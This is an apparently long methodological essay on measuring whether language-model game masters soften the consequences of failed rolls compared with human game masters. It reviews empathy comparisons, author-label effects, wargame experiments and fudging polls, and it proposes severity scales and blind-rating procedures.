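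This analysis doesn't fully control for length. The longest quarter of doctors' replies started at about 62 words, while the middle half of ChatGPT's ran from 168 to 245 words. Doctors who write more may also give better advice, so length may not explain the whole change. The evaluators were also coauthors, which could have influenced them even though they didn't know who wrote each reply.

One question concerned a swallowed toothpick, and both replies said it would probably do no harm. The doctor's short reply received 2.00 for empathy and ChatGPT's longer one 4.33. Raters might also score the severity of the same broken leg differently depending on how the game master describes it.

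Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the humans a better chance. They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and recruited 13 experts, mostly psychologists, who knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Each expert answered nine scenes, and the other experts voted for the best replies. The researchers also chose the best of several ChatGPT replies to each scene.

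The raters were 830 members of the public. For each scene, they read either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random, and rated it on five statements, such as whether it was caring and understanding. Total scores could range from 5 to 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the therapists 26.12.

ChatGPT's replies were again longer, at 1.91 times the length of the human replies. Hatch and colleagues had software score the replies for qualities such as empathy, then adjusted those scores for length and for the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns. ChatGPT's advantage in empathy fell from 0.75 standard deviations to 0.25, and its advantage in making a connection fell from 1.00 to 0.83. After the adjustment, neither advantage was reliably different from zero.

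However, its advantage in cultural competence grew from 0.81 to 0.97 after the adjustment. There were only 36 replies, too few to adjust for six features precisely. Hatch and colleagues didn't adjust the public's ratings, so we can't tell how much length affected those.

Matching lengths in advance avoids some of these problems. Nov, Singh and Mann did this in an early experiment, *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), by asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. Giving every author the same upper limit is less effective. *RECOM* (2026) told five small models to answer Reddit questions in under 50 words, and their average reply lengths still ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words.

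Models don't always outperform doctors in later medical comparisons. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) covers eight studies of empathy, in which models generally matched or outperformed them. But in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), a study of end-of-life care, health professionals rated texts by doctors and by AI about equally for empathy. They gave the highest ratings to AI drafts that doctors had revised.

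Ratings also depend on the task. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), patients reviewing cancer messages gave doctors and a chatbot similar trust ratings for patient education. For medical decisions, they rated the doctors "mostly trustworthy" in 49.5 per cent of ratings and the chatbot in 11.7 per cent. We therefore can't use results from medicine to predict how a model's style would affect raters of game scenes.

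### Beliefs about who wrote the reply

Blind raters can still guess who wrote a reply. In the therapy experiment, the public correctly identified 56.1 per cent of the therapists' replies and 51.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, only slightly better than chance. Accuracy varied widely between scenes. People recognized the therapist 77.8 per cent of the time in one scene and 33.2 per cent in another, where two-thirds of them took the therapist for ChatGPT.

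Their guesses were closely related to their ratings. Replies that people attributed to a therapist averaged 29.46, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.78. This 5.7-point gap is more than three times the gap between replies that therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote. However, people guessed after rating, so some may have guessed ChatGPT because they disliked the reply.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated cause from effect by assigning the author's label at random. They took 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues, with both replies to each. Each of 1,454 people read one reply and learned, truthfully or not, that a doctor or a chatbot had written it. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

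| Text | Labelled as a chatbot's | Labelled as a doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |

The text made a difference of about 1 point and the label about 0.3. Both effects are credible, though the groups may not have been fully comparable. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed several checks, including remembering the stated author. Of those kept, 978 had seen the doctor label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the checks removed different kinds of people from each group, the label's true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller.

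Trained assistants who didn't know who had written each reply also coded the wording. They found more reassurance in ChatGPT's replies, but the difference was modest, at 0.44 standard deviations. The doctors seemed more hurried, and this difference was much larger, at 1.82 standard deviations. Raters might likewise find a terse human game master harsh, even if the consequence for the player was mild.

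We can estimate how much beliefs would distort a comparison. Suppose raters believe that a model wrote a share *a* of the model's replies and a share *b* of the human ones. If that belief changes a score by *k* points, it shifts the difference between the groups by

(*a* − *b*) × *k*

In the therapy experiment, *a* was 51.2 per cent and *b* was 43.9 per cent, a difference of 0.073. If the label effect were 0.3 points, as Ruben and colleagues measured, the shift would be only 0.073 × 0.3, or about 0.02 points. Raters can guess who wrote a reply without shifting the comparison much, as long as they suspect human and model replies about equally often.

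But raters sometimes detect models almost perfectly. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines, and evaluators at three levels of expertise recognized between 98.6 and 100 per cent of ChatGPT's replies. If they had also recognized the doctors' replies, *a* − *b* would have been close to 1, and nearly the whole label effect would have entered the comparison even with names removed. A severity study should ask its raters to guess the author after they finish scoring, so that readers can see how well the blinding worked.

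Beliefs could either increase or decrease severity. In *Playing the Imitation Game*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) had 142 people play levels of Super Mario Bros. and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Human designers made half of the 60 levels, and various programs generated the other half. After each level, the players guessed its maker and rated their experience. They guessed correctly 53 per cent of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

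On average, players rated levels they believed to be human-made 3.72 out of 5 for fun, and levels they believed to be AI-generated 2.92. They also rated the supposedly AI-generated levels as more frustrating (3.60 against 2.84) and slightly more challenging. Whether a human or an AI had actually made a level had no significant effect on any rating. As in the therapy experiment, players' beliefs could have affected their ratings, but a frustrating level could also have made players suspect that an AI had made it.

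Raters who expect AI to be frustrating may see its consequences as harsher than they are, which would hide softening, while raters who have heard that chatbots are too nice to players may see the same consequences as milder than they are and perceive softening that isn't there.

The severity of a consequence can also affect raters' guesses about who wrote it. One of Bazzaz and Cooper's levels had an enemy right beside the starting point. One player thought this was a human prank, while another thought no human would design a level that way. Raters who expect models to spare the thief may attribute a fatal fall to a person. Adjusting severity scores for the guessed author would then remove some of the real difference between people and models. Randomly assigned author labels, like those used by Ruben and colleagues, avoid this problem because the reply can't influence them.

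### Rewording a human's text

A model's reply differs from a person's in both content and style, while rewording a human text comes closer to changing the style alone. In *Once Upon a Time There Was a LLM*, Doukeris, Preuss and Barbero (2025) did this with *Beneath Floes*, a human-written text game in which the player chooses how the story continues. They gave each paragraph to GPT-4o with the instruction "rewrite this" and put the results into a copy of the game.

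Ten people played both versions side by side. Six correctly identified the model's version, and eight preferred it. Neither result is strong evidence with so few players. If everyone had answered at random, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of at least six being right, and about a 5 per cent chance of at least eight preferring the model's version.

In a second test, 43 people read five versions of one paragraph and judged whether a human or an AI wrote each.

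| Version | Judged to be human-written |
|---|---|
| Human original | 65.7% |
| Rewritten as simply as possible | 62.8% |
| Rewritten to pass as human | 62.1% |
| Rewritten with no further instruction | 45% |
| Rewritten to be as realistic as possible | 40% |

Doukeris and colleagues suggest that readers associate simpler text with human authors. Readers tended to guess AI more often for the versions they found more complex, but the correlation across the five versions wasn't statistically significant. Five versions of one paragraph are too few to establish a pattern, and everyone saw them in the same order.

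The more useful finding is that the instruction seemed to matter a lot. With the same model and original paragraph, the share of readers who thought a human had written the result ranged from 40 to 62.8 per cent across instructions. A study of game masters that tests only one prompt may therefore be measuring the style that prompt produces. Readers most often judged the human original to be human-written, but on average they ranked it last.

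Rewording a reply can easily change its content, though. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model improve popular Reddit replies to people struggling with self-discipline. Blind raters with experience of giving advice ranked the improved human replies best overall, and were less likely to suspect AI in them than in improved replies that GPT-4o had originally written. But the model's task was to identify gaps in the advice and revise it, so it could change the content as well as the wording. The raters may have preferred the new advice, the new style or both.

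### Separating style from events

A severity study can use rewording as a control if the events stay fixed. A model rewords each human game master's reply in its own style, keeping every consequence the same, and blind raters score the result along with the other replies. For decision point *i*, let *R*ᵢ be the mean severity of the reworded human replies. The difference between people and the model then splits into two parts:

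*H*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ = (*H*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ) + (*R*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ)

The first part measures the effect of style by comparing descriptions of the same events in different words. In the second part, the wording is similar but the events differ, so the comparison measures whether the model chose milder consequences.

Suppose the human replies to the gorge scene average 3, the reworded versions 2.6 and the model's own replies 2. Of the 1-point difference, 0.4 comes from style and 0.6 from events. If the reworded versions had also averaged 2, the model would only have sounded softer. If the model's vivid prose had instead made the same injuries seem worse and raised the reworded average to 3.4, the difference in events would be 1.4 points, and style would have hidden 0.4 points of the softening.

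For example, a human game master might write: "You miss the ledge and fall. Your leg breaks. Your pack is gone." A fair rewording could be: "Your fingers close on empty air, and you plummet into the gorge. Bone cracks as you land, leaving your leg broken, and your pack is nowhere to be found." Both versions contain a fall, a broken leg and a lost pack. Adding a friendly shepherd on the path below would change the events, because the player's thief would then have someone to ask for help.

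Someone who isn't rating severity should check each rewording against a list of the injuries, losses, dangers and chances of recovery in the original. If the model turns a broken leg into a sprain and nobody notices, the reworded version's severity score will fall and the researcher will wrongly attribute the drop to style. The researcher should correct these errors before the rating begins but also count them, because a model that keeps reducing injuries when asked only to reword them is softening.

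Length needs a separate comparison. The model could produce one rewording at the original length and another at the typical length of its own replies, and the difference between their scores would show the effect of the added words. A checker should confirm that the added words introduce no new consequences, so that any change in severity comes from length. Raters could agree with one another and still share a bias towards length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*, a comparison of two ways for lawyers to judge legal documents, that raters can agree by relying on surface cues that are only loosely connected to quality.

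As with the Keepers and their rephrased scenes, no rater should see both versions of the same reply. If the difference between the two versions varied by about 1 point from scene to scene, 60 scenes would be enough to estimate the average effect of style to within about 0.25 points.

The reworded replies may also make raters suspect a model, so the first part of the equation includes the effect of that belief. To separate this effect from that of the wording, the researcher could give another group of raters the same replies with randomly assigned author labels. As a further check, the researcher could have the model reword its own replies. Their style should barely change, so if their severity scores fall, the rewording is probably dropping or weakening consequences.

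## Setting up the scenarios, the game masters and the form of the replies

A full test of softening needs scenes that nobody has ruled on, human game masters to rule on them, and guidelines for the form of replies. The protocol can start from the thief's leap over the gorge and borrow from an experiment that gave experts and language models the same written crisis.

### Experts and models in the same wargame

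For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and grouped them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Over two moves, the teams chose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or calling up reserves. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were given the same scenario and options, and each simulated 80 games.

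GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means that the difference wasn't statistically significant, and 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, which is cautious, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. An overall score for aggression could have hidden these differences because they go in opposite directions.

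These models are too old to show how current ones would choose, but the experiment offers lessons about design. The human teams argued among themselves, while a single model wrote the lines for every member of its team, and its imaginary advisers rarely disagreed. The researchers had also told the models to imitate a human team. A model that imitates people badly may behave quite differently when it acts for itself, so a study of softening should ask models to run the game rather than guess what a human game master would do.

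Lamparth and colleagues also tried describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed the models' choices. A researcher who has a model play forty different game masters to save money might therefore get much the same replies from all of them.

### Varying the leap

One gorge scene can show whether a model is soft about one fall. To learn when models soften, researchers should vary how much the character could lose, how foolish the action is and how badly the dice fall. With a target of 15, the leap has twelve versions:

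| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Stakes | A muddy ditch, or a gorge 30 feet deep |
| Recklessness | Guards block every other way out, or an unguarded bridge stands nearby |
| Total on the dice | 9, 14 or 18 |

The stakes matter because a model might readily injure characters but never let one die. Recklessness matters because some game masters may treat a player who ignores the bridge more harshly than one who had no choice. The totals of 9 and 14 both fail, but a game master may treat the 14 as a near miss and let the thief grab the ledge. If people distinguish between the two totals but a model gives the thief the same scraped knee for both, the model's leniency will appear mostly at 9.

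Researchers could write twelve basic scenes, such as a leap across a gorge, a lie to a guard and a theft from a sleeping ogre, and prepare a version of each scene for the same twelve combinations of features. To avoid showing anyone the same scene repeatedly, they can divide the versions among twelve groups of game masters so that each person answers every scene once and sees every combination once. The models answer all 144 versions.

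The total of 18 is a success, so a third of these scenes are controls. Researchers should add four scenes with harmless actions, such as the thief retying a boot on the safe side of the gorge. Some game masters make every scene menacing, and the controls help measure that habit. If people are 1 point more severe than a model after failures and 0.3 points more severe after harmless actions, only 0.7 points of the gap are specific to failure. The controls also make it harder for game masters to guess that the study is about harshness. A very severe reply to a harmless action may also be a sign that the game master isn't paying attention.

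Most scenes should state whether the action succeeded, and a few can let the game master decide whether a roll is needed and what its target is. Some game masters will ignore a stated failure and, for example, let a thief land safely after a failed jump. Researchers should keep those replies and count them separately, because ignoring a failed roll is one of the clearest forms of leniency.

### The text before the ruling

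Every game master reads the same short history before ruling, because games played separately soon diverge too much to compare. These histories should be written without a model's help, by people who are neither game masters nor raters in the study. In the Call of Cthulhu test, the false-pass rate was eight times as high on one model's samples as on another's, so the choice of writer can matter more than anything the researchers meant to vary. Having three or four writers, each writing a few scenes, would limit the influence of any one person's taste.

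Earlier events in the history also set expectations. If a companion lost a hand in the previous room, readers will assume the game is brutal. Each history could therefore include one mild setback and one narrow escape, in about 200 words.

The text must also name the rules, because games treat death very differently. *Death Rules* (St.Jacques and Tobin, 2020) surveyed how rulebooks handle it. In the horror game Ten Candles, every character has to die by the end. In Dungeons & Dragons, characters become harder to kill as they gain levels, while in the related game Pathfinder they become easier to kill.

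The thief's condition matters just as much. Suppose the fall does 11 points of damage, close to the average for 30 feet under the standard rules. A veteran thief with 20 of 24 hit points is left with 9. A beginner with 3 of 8 dies at once, because the 8 points of damage left over after the character reaches 0 equal the character's maximum. If the text leaves out the hit points, one game master may picture the veteran and another the beginner, and the difference between their rulings will look like a difference in mercy.

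The study's text also needs a sentence about tone. The forum thread *A DMG for all of us* quotes a list of questions from the 2024 Dungeon Master's Guide, including whether a game is gritty or cinematic and serious or silly. Home groups often settle such matters in a "session zero", a conversation before the first game. The study can settle them by stating that the adventure is serious, that characters can die and that the player has agreed to this.

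A small pilot will show which scenes confuse people. Ying and colleagues distinguish disagreement about a question's answer from disagreement about what the question means. If some game masters spare the thief because they assumed there was a rope, the writers should fix the scene. They should leave it unchanged if everyone understood it and some were kinder, since those differences are part of the human baseline.

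### When the first reply kills the character

The study needs some second turns to catch game masters who later undo the harm. A player message written in advance may not fit the first reply. For example, "I crawl to the river and hide" works after a broken leg but makes no sense if the first reply killed the thief or put the thief safely across the gorge.

Dropping the scenes that cannot continue would bias the results. Suppose that two of ten human game masters kill the thief, which scores 5, and the other eight average 2.5. The human mean is 3, but it falls to 2.5 if the researchers keep only the scenes that can continue. A model that averages 2.5 and never kills anyone would then no longer look more lenient than the humans.

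A simple rule avoids the problem by counting every first reply, including deaths, and never letting the second turn depend on it. In the wargame, for example, the president used the AI weapon and it killed members of the Chinese militia whatever a team advised in the first move, so every team started the second move from the same events. This let Lamparth and colleagues compare later choices directly. Among teams that first made de-escalatory choices, 65 per cent of the human teams later chose aggressive actions, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the three models. The human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 per cent.

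In the role-playing study, the second turn can use a different thief in a different game, so that nobody has to revive a character who died earlier. This thief already has a broken leg, and the player says he sprints for the trees. The game master can let the injury affect the sprint, forget about it or send a healer.

A drawback of this rule is that human game masters never rule on injuries they themselves caused, and some might feel sorry for the player and undo that harm. To study this, researchers could continue a few scenes from each game master's own reply. In those scenes, a character who dies should keep the severity score for death on the second turn unless the game master reverses the death. St.Jacques and Tobin define a character's death as the end of the player's control, which includes permanent madness in Call of Cthulhu. The same scoring rule could cover all such endings.

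### Choosing the human game masters

To test whether language models are softer than human game masters, researchers need to specify which humans they mean. Veterans may rule differently from beginners, and Keepers used to Call of Cthulhu, where characters die often, may rule differently from people who run other games. Professionals might hesitate to kill a paying customer's character. A sensible first group would be people who have run at least 20 sessions of current Dungeons & Dragons for friends, since most players would compare a chatbot with a home game. Professionals could form a second group with separate results, because companies that sell AI services also want to keep their customers.

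Recruiting only through online communities would skew the sample. In *How Do Dungeon Masters and Players Contribute to the Needs Satisfaction*, McLaren, Oades and Derry surveyed 1,120 Dungeons & Dragons players through Facebook and Reddit groups. Only 17 per cent were women, compared with 40 per cent in community data they cite. Notices in game shops and clubs would reach other people.

Some recruits will also be in the habit of getting help from a chatbot. *Dungeons & Dragons Twitter, YouTube, and Facebook Poll Results* (Shea, 2017), an archive Shea still updates, includes a September 2024 poll in which 30 per cent of 3,700 respondents said they regularly used generative AI to prepare for or play role-playing games. If a few participants paste the gorge scene into a chatbot, the human baseline will partly consist of model replies, and any softening will look smaller. The study should forbid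 this, record whether participants typed or pasted their replies, and ask about AI use afterwards.

One respected expert can't replace a group of game masters. Cowley and colleagues criticize a well-known claim that a program had beaten humans at classifying images, because only one person represented the humans. Experience may improve a game master's games, but it doesn't make their level of severity the correct one. The four human scores for the gorge ranged from 1 to 4, so a model could look soft or harsh depending on which game master the researchers chose as the expert.

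A famous broadcast game has the same weakness, and its game master also has to please an audience. *Performing Meaning Against All Odds*, an article about dice in the show Dimension 20, notes that this audience can be large. Most players don't seem to want their home games to imitate such shows. In one of Shea's polls of 713 players, 84 per cent were happy with their games as they were, and 16 per cent wished they were more like the streamed ones.

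### How often people spare the characters

Human game masters often change results that the rules have already settled. Players call this fudging, and several informal polls have asked about it.

Shea's polls give the largest numbers. In 2017, 70 per cent of 914 Dungeon Masters said they hid their dice, which makes fudging easy. In 2021, 92 per cent of 1,321 were willing to change a monster's hit points after a fight had begun, which can help or hurt the players. In another 2017 poll, of 523 Dungeon Masters, 70 per cent said they regularly both raised and lowered hit points, 4 per cent only raised them and 1 per cent only lowered them. The polls show that Dungeon Masters interfere with the rules a lot, but not that this mostly helps the players. We have to rely for that on Gary Alan Fine's early fieldwork, which found that changes usually favoured the players.

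Other polls also report high rates of fudging, but the evidence is weaker. EN World, a site for role-players, reports second-hand that over 90 per cent of game masters in a poll on another site fudged rolls behind the screen. In the forum thread *To fudge or not to fudge*, one poster puts the share at 76 per cent by counting everyone who answered "almost never" as a fudger. That figure would include people who changed one roll in ten years along with those who change one every evening.

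None of these polls measures how often game masters soften a given bad roll. They also cover only people who saw the question and chose to answer, as Shea warns. We can't use them to predict rulings at the gorge, which is a good reason to collect rulings there.

Characters still die in many human-run games. In the forum poll *How often do characters die in your campaigns?*, only 11 of 74 voters reported no deaths. More than half reported one to three, and about a fifth said that the entire party died in at least half of their campaigns. A human baseline will therefore probably include both rescues and deaths.

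Players disagree about whether Dungeon Masters should fudge rolls. In *Do you want your DM to fudge?*, another forum poll, 24 per cent of 198 voters said yes, 39 per cent almost never and 37 per cent never. McLaren and colleagues found the same split in their survey, where respondents often brought up fudging although neither question mentioned it. Some players liked an occasional changed roll if it made the game more enjoyable. Others had seen Dungeon Masters turn successes into failures and wanted rolls left unchanged. Not all players dread losing a character, either. In a poll that Shea archived, 72 per cent of 631 players said they always or sometimes had fun when their character died.

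The official 2024 guide allows both hidden and open rolls, so the human baseline can't serve as a correct answer. Some players may prefer a model that is more lenient than the human game masters.

Fixed dice rolls could make the human baseline harsher than the games the same people run at home. At home, a kind Dungeon Master could secretly turn a fatal hit into a miss, but in the study everyone knows that the thief's leap failed. Some game masters may compensate by narrating a gentler fall, while others may feel bound by the result.

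Two extra scenes would use hidden rolls. In one, a guard shoots at the thief, and the game master's die shows a 20, enough to kill. The instructions say that the game master alone sees the die and may announce any result. Researchers would compare how often human game masters and models let the arrow kill the thief. Models need the same explicit permission as people, or they may honour the roll simply because they were told to follow the rules.

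### The same brief for everyone

The human game masters and the models should get the same instructions, word for word. A plain brief could read, "You are the game master. Decide what happens to the thief and write your next reply to the player. Stop before the player's next choice." A harsh brief would add, "Give bad rolls and bad decisions severe consequences."

Each human game master should receive one of the two briefs at random, because someone who has read the harsh one can't forget it. Models can answer under both, in a new conversation each time. The invented results below show why both briefs should be tested on people too.

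| Mean severity after failures | Plain brief | Harsh brief |
|---|---|---|
| Human game masters | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Model | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Difference *D* | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Here the model is soft by default but almost as harsh as people when asked to be, so a player could correct the softness with a one-sentence request. If *D* had stayed at 1.0 under both briefs, the request would have raised the model's severity and people's by the same amount, and the softness would be harder to remove. Giving the harsh brief only to the model would mean comparing its score of 3.5 with people's 3.0, which would make the model look like the harsher game master.

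An added instruction can also have unexpected effects. In the wargame, Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the priorities were included, perhaps because it put protecting service members above avoiding escalation. An instruction to make consequences harsh could likewise make the description bloodier without doing the thief any more lasting harm.

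Both groups should write their replies without a live audience, and researchers should promise the human game masters that no one will publish their names with their rulings. Five minutes per scene gives a person time to read 200 words and write about 100. With twelve basic scenes, four harmless ones, two hidden rolls and two second turns, the task takes 100 minutes, so it is best split into two sittings. A model needs only seconds, so giving both groups equal time would mean little. Researchers can instead equalize the number of attempts by allowing one reply each, with no second draft and no choosing the best of several. Hatch and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than one attempt in the therapy experiment.

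Some differences will remain. A human game master who has just killed two characters may spare the third, while a model in a new conversation has no memory of the earlier scenes. Researchers could randomize the order of scenes for people and run each model once through a full set of 20 scenes in a single conversation. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for any important differences between the human and AI tests, which would include this difference in memory.

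### What written replies leave out

Most game masters don't normally work this way. Acharya, Mateas and Wardrip-Fruin (2021) interviewed game masters for *Story Improvisation in Tabletop Roleplaying Games* and described them as responding in real time to what players do and want to see. A game master who sees a player reach for the dice can ask, "Are you sure? It's a long way down," and the player might then walk to the bridge. Wilbraham notes that players can also persuade a game master to change a ruling after a misunderstanding about the situation.

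A single written reply has no room for either exchange. A merciful person who would have warned the player can only soften the fall. The scene should therefore make clear that the player has heard about the drop and still wants to jump. The thief's choice is then equally informed for every game master, but the comparison leaves out warnings, which may be the most common way people keep characters alive.

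The loss is smaller for people who already play by text. Online play is common, though much of it uses voice. In Shea's 2023 poll of 2,900 people, 46 per cent played mainly in person and 41 per cent mainly online. Researchers should ask participants how they usually play and compare the severity of rulings by those used to writing with rulings by the rest. They could also have some game masters rule on the same scenes aloud, with an actor as the player, and have raters score the transcripts. If spoken rulings were much milder than written ones, a model that seemed lenient compared with the written replies might be about as severe as game masters are in ordinary spoken play.

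### How long a reply may be

Raters can respond to a reply's length as well as its events, so the study should require replies of 80 to 120 words in one condition and leave length free in another. It would randomly assign each human game master to one condition and test the models in both.

A length band could tempt people to pad their replies with scenery, so the instructions should state what a reply should cover. Wilbraham cites a game master's guide by Alexander that lists the most important things to report after a player's action: how it succeeded or failed, any complications and the consequences. Any human or model whose reply falls outside the band gets one chance to revise it, and the researchers keep both versions in case the revision changes what happens to the thief.

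Limiting the length of a reply can change the events in it. A model with unlimited space might write 250 words in which the thief falls, breaks a leg and meets a shepherd with bandages. At 100 words, the same model may leave out the shepherd and so look harsher. The wargame gives some reason to expect effects like this. When Lamparth and colleagues had models write out the team's discussion, in blocks of about 350 words, before choosing, longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. That brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. The free-length condition is therefore essential, because it shows what players would get from a model with no length limit.

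It may seem easier to let everyone write freely and then adjust the scores for length with statistics. Suppose that human replies average 60 words and a severity of 3, while a model's average 180 words and a severity of 2. Let *k* be the drop in severity that goes with each extra word, and *d* the difference between the authors that remains at equal length. The model's replies are 120 words longer and 1 point milder, so

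1 = *d* + 120*k*

If every human reply had exactly 60 words and every model reply exactly 180, the scores couldn't determine *d*, because they would fit equally well whether the difference was due entirely to the author (*k* = 0) or entirely to length (*k* = 1/120). Real replies vary in length, so software can estimate *k* from the variation within each group. If the estimate were 1/240, the adjusted difference *d* would be 0.5, and length would account for half of the softening.

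Whether adjusting for length should remove the difference in severity depends on why the longer replies were milder. If flowing prose makes a broken leg sound less serious, the adjustment removes a bias in the raters. But if the model uses its extra words to have the shepherd bandage the thief, the outcome itself is milder, and the adjustment removes part of the softening that the study set out to measure. The same equation fits both cases, so it does not distinguish them. The adjusted figure also relies on guesswork when human and model replies barely overlap in length, because it estimates how severe a 180-word human reply would be when almost nobody wrote one.

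The main result should therefore be the unadjusted difference at free length, with the difference inside the band beside it. If *D* is 1.0 at free length and 0.6 inside the band, the model is still softer when it writes about as much as people do. The remaining 0.4 could come from how raters respond to long replies, from events the model adds when it has room, or from changes in the human replies, since people who would normally write 40 words now have to write at least 80. Comparing each group's mean severity across the two conditions shows which group changed. Checking the model's long replies for added events, such as the arrival of a shepherd, a rope or a passing healer, shows how much of the change comes from those events.

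## Rating severity blind and analysing the results

After collecting the replies, researchers need a scale that gives the same loss the same score whoever describes it. The simplest scale grades each loss by how long it lasts and how hard it is to repair.

| Score | Cost to the character | Example at the gorge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The thief lands safely |
| 1 | A setback that ends with the scene | The thief catches the ledge and loses a few seconds climbing up |
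| 2 | A minor injury or loss that a night's rest or a few coins will fix | A twisted ankle or a lost rope |
| 3 | A loss that takes real effort, money or help to repair | A deep cut or a lost pack |
| 4 | An injury or loss that limits the character for the rest of the adventure | A broken leg, or capture by the guards |
| 5 | A permanent injury, or a death that magic can undo | A crushed hand, or death when the group can pay for a revival |
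| 6 | Permanent death or another irreversible loss of the character | Death with no way back |

A thief's death scored 5 in an earlier example because Dungeons & Dragons has ways to bring characters back. Each scene should state whether the character could be revived, because otherwise some raters will score the same death 5 and others 6.

Each reply gets the score of its most severe consequence. If raters added the scores together, a broken leg and a lost pack would total 7, which is higher than the score for permanent death.

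Some published games grade harm in a similar way. In Fate Core, a rules system for many kinds of story, Fate SRD's *Resolving Attacks* divides lasting harm into mild, moderate and severe consequences. After successful treatment, these take a scene, a session and a whole scenario to clear, so they roughly match scores of 2, 3 and 4. An "extreme" consequence changes the character permanently, so it would be a 5, while near misses cause only "stress", which clears soon after the fight. Fate grades social and emotional harm on the same levels. It counts damage to a reputation as moderate, so raters could give a 3 to a failed lie that turns the town against the thief.

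Recovery time is a better guide to severity than the name of an injury. In Walking Mind's *Harm in Blades in the Dark* (2017), a human game master describes giving a character a "severe" consequence from gas, then letting it clear once the character had time to walk it off. That would score only 1 or 2 on the scale above. The game master had also become more hesitant to inflict harm because recovery used up activities the players enjoyed. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a game's healing rules can make human game masters more lenient, so everyone in the study needs the same rules.

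### Threatened and realised harm

Blades in the Dark, a game about a gang of criminals, separates the harm a character faces from the harm they suffer. In an example from its *Stress & Trauma* rules, a character called Cross is stabbed in the chest and faces level 3 harm, a punctured lung. The player spends 4 stress to resist, and the game master reduces the harm to a level 2 chest wound. Recording only the chest wound would leave out the threatened punctured lung and the 4 stress spent to avoid it.

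Raters should therefore score every reply for both realised harm and threatened harm. Realised harm is what the character has lost by the end of the reply. Threatened harm is the worst outcome that the reply presents as a real possibility, even if the character escapes it. The threatened harm score can't be lower than the realised harm score.

In the terse reply from the rewording example, the thief fails the jump, falls, breaks a leg and loses the pack. That reply scores 4 for both realised and threatened harm. Another reply to the same failed jump reads, "Your fingers catch the crumbling ledge. Jagged rocks wait far below, and one slip means death. With a last desperate heave, you haul yourself up, shaken but unhurt." It scores 1 for realised harm and 5 for threatened harm, so it is the gentler ruling even though it mentions death.

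A model that often writes replies like the second could match human game masters on threatened harm and still score much lower on realised harm. Players might enjoy the danger at first and then notice that it never leads to harm.

Some replies will end on an open threat, such as a guard aiming a crossbow. A game master used to Blades in the Dark may stop there on purpose to let the player resist. The realised score for such a reply is 0 for now, but the scenes that continue from a game master's own reply can show whether the guard ever shoots.

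### Rating the prose and a plain list

Vivid prose can influence raters even when they have written anchors, so one group should score the full replies and another should score plain lists of what changed for the character. The list for the first gorge reply would be "leg broken, pack lost, thief at the bottom of the gorge", and the list for the second would be "no injury, nothing lost, a few seconds' delay". Two people who don't rate severity would each write their own version of every list, and a third would settle any differences. Both groups of raters would read the scene first, because the same fall is more serious for a beginner than for a veteran.

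The average realised scores for the two replies might look like this:

| | Fall and broken leg | Catch at the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Plain list | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The terse description makes the broken leg seem slightly milder, and the jagged rocks make a harmless outcome seem worse. If this happened throughout the study, human replies might average 3.0 when rated from the prose and 3.1 when rated from the lists, while the model's replies might average 2.5 and 1.9. The difference *D* would then be 0.5 from the prose but 1.2 from the lists, so the terse human writing and the model's dramatic writing would together have hidden more than half of the model's softening.

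The lists remove style altogether, along with most clues about the author, whereas the rewording control changes the style of a human reply. The lists can also leave out details that affect severity. A distant village with a healer may matter to a thief with a broken leg, so the lists should include chances of recovery. If a reply's two scores differ by 2 points or more, someone should check whether the list left something out.

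The researchers should choose the main measure before collecting any replies. Realised harm from the full prose is the best choice because players read the prose. The results should report *D* from the lists alongside it.

### Calibrating the raters

Raters should know the game but shouldn't have served as game masters in the study. They would first practise on about 20 replies to other scenes, covering all seven severity levels. At each level, half the replies should be written by people and half by models. Otherwise, raters could learn to associate one style with mild outcomes. The raters would score these replies alone and then discuss their disagreements. If three raters give a lost pack a 2 because the thief could buy another, and three give it a 4 because it held the only map, the scale needs a clearer rule about items the story depends on.

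The raters would then score a second set of practice replies without discussion, to measure how well they agree. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* suggests at least 30 varied items and three raters for this kind of estimate. After this stage, the scale should stay fixed and the raters should work separately, because raters who confer can agree without having judged the replies independently.

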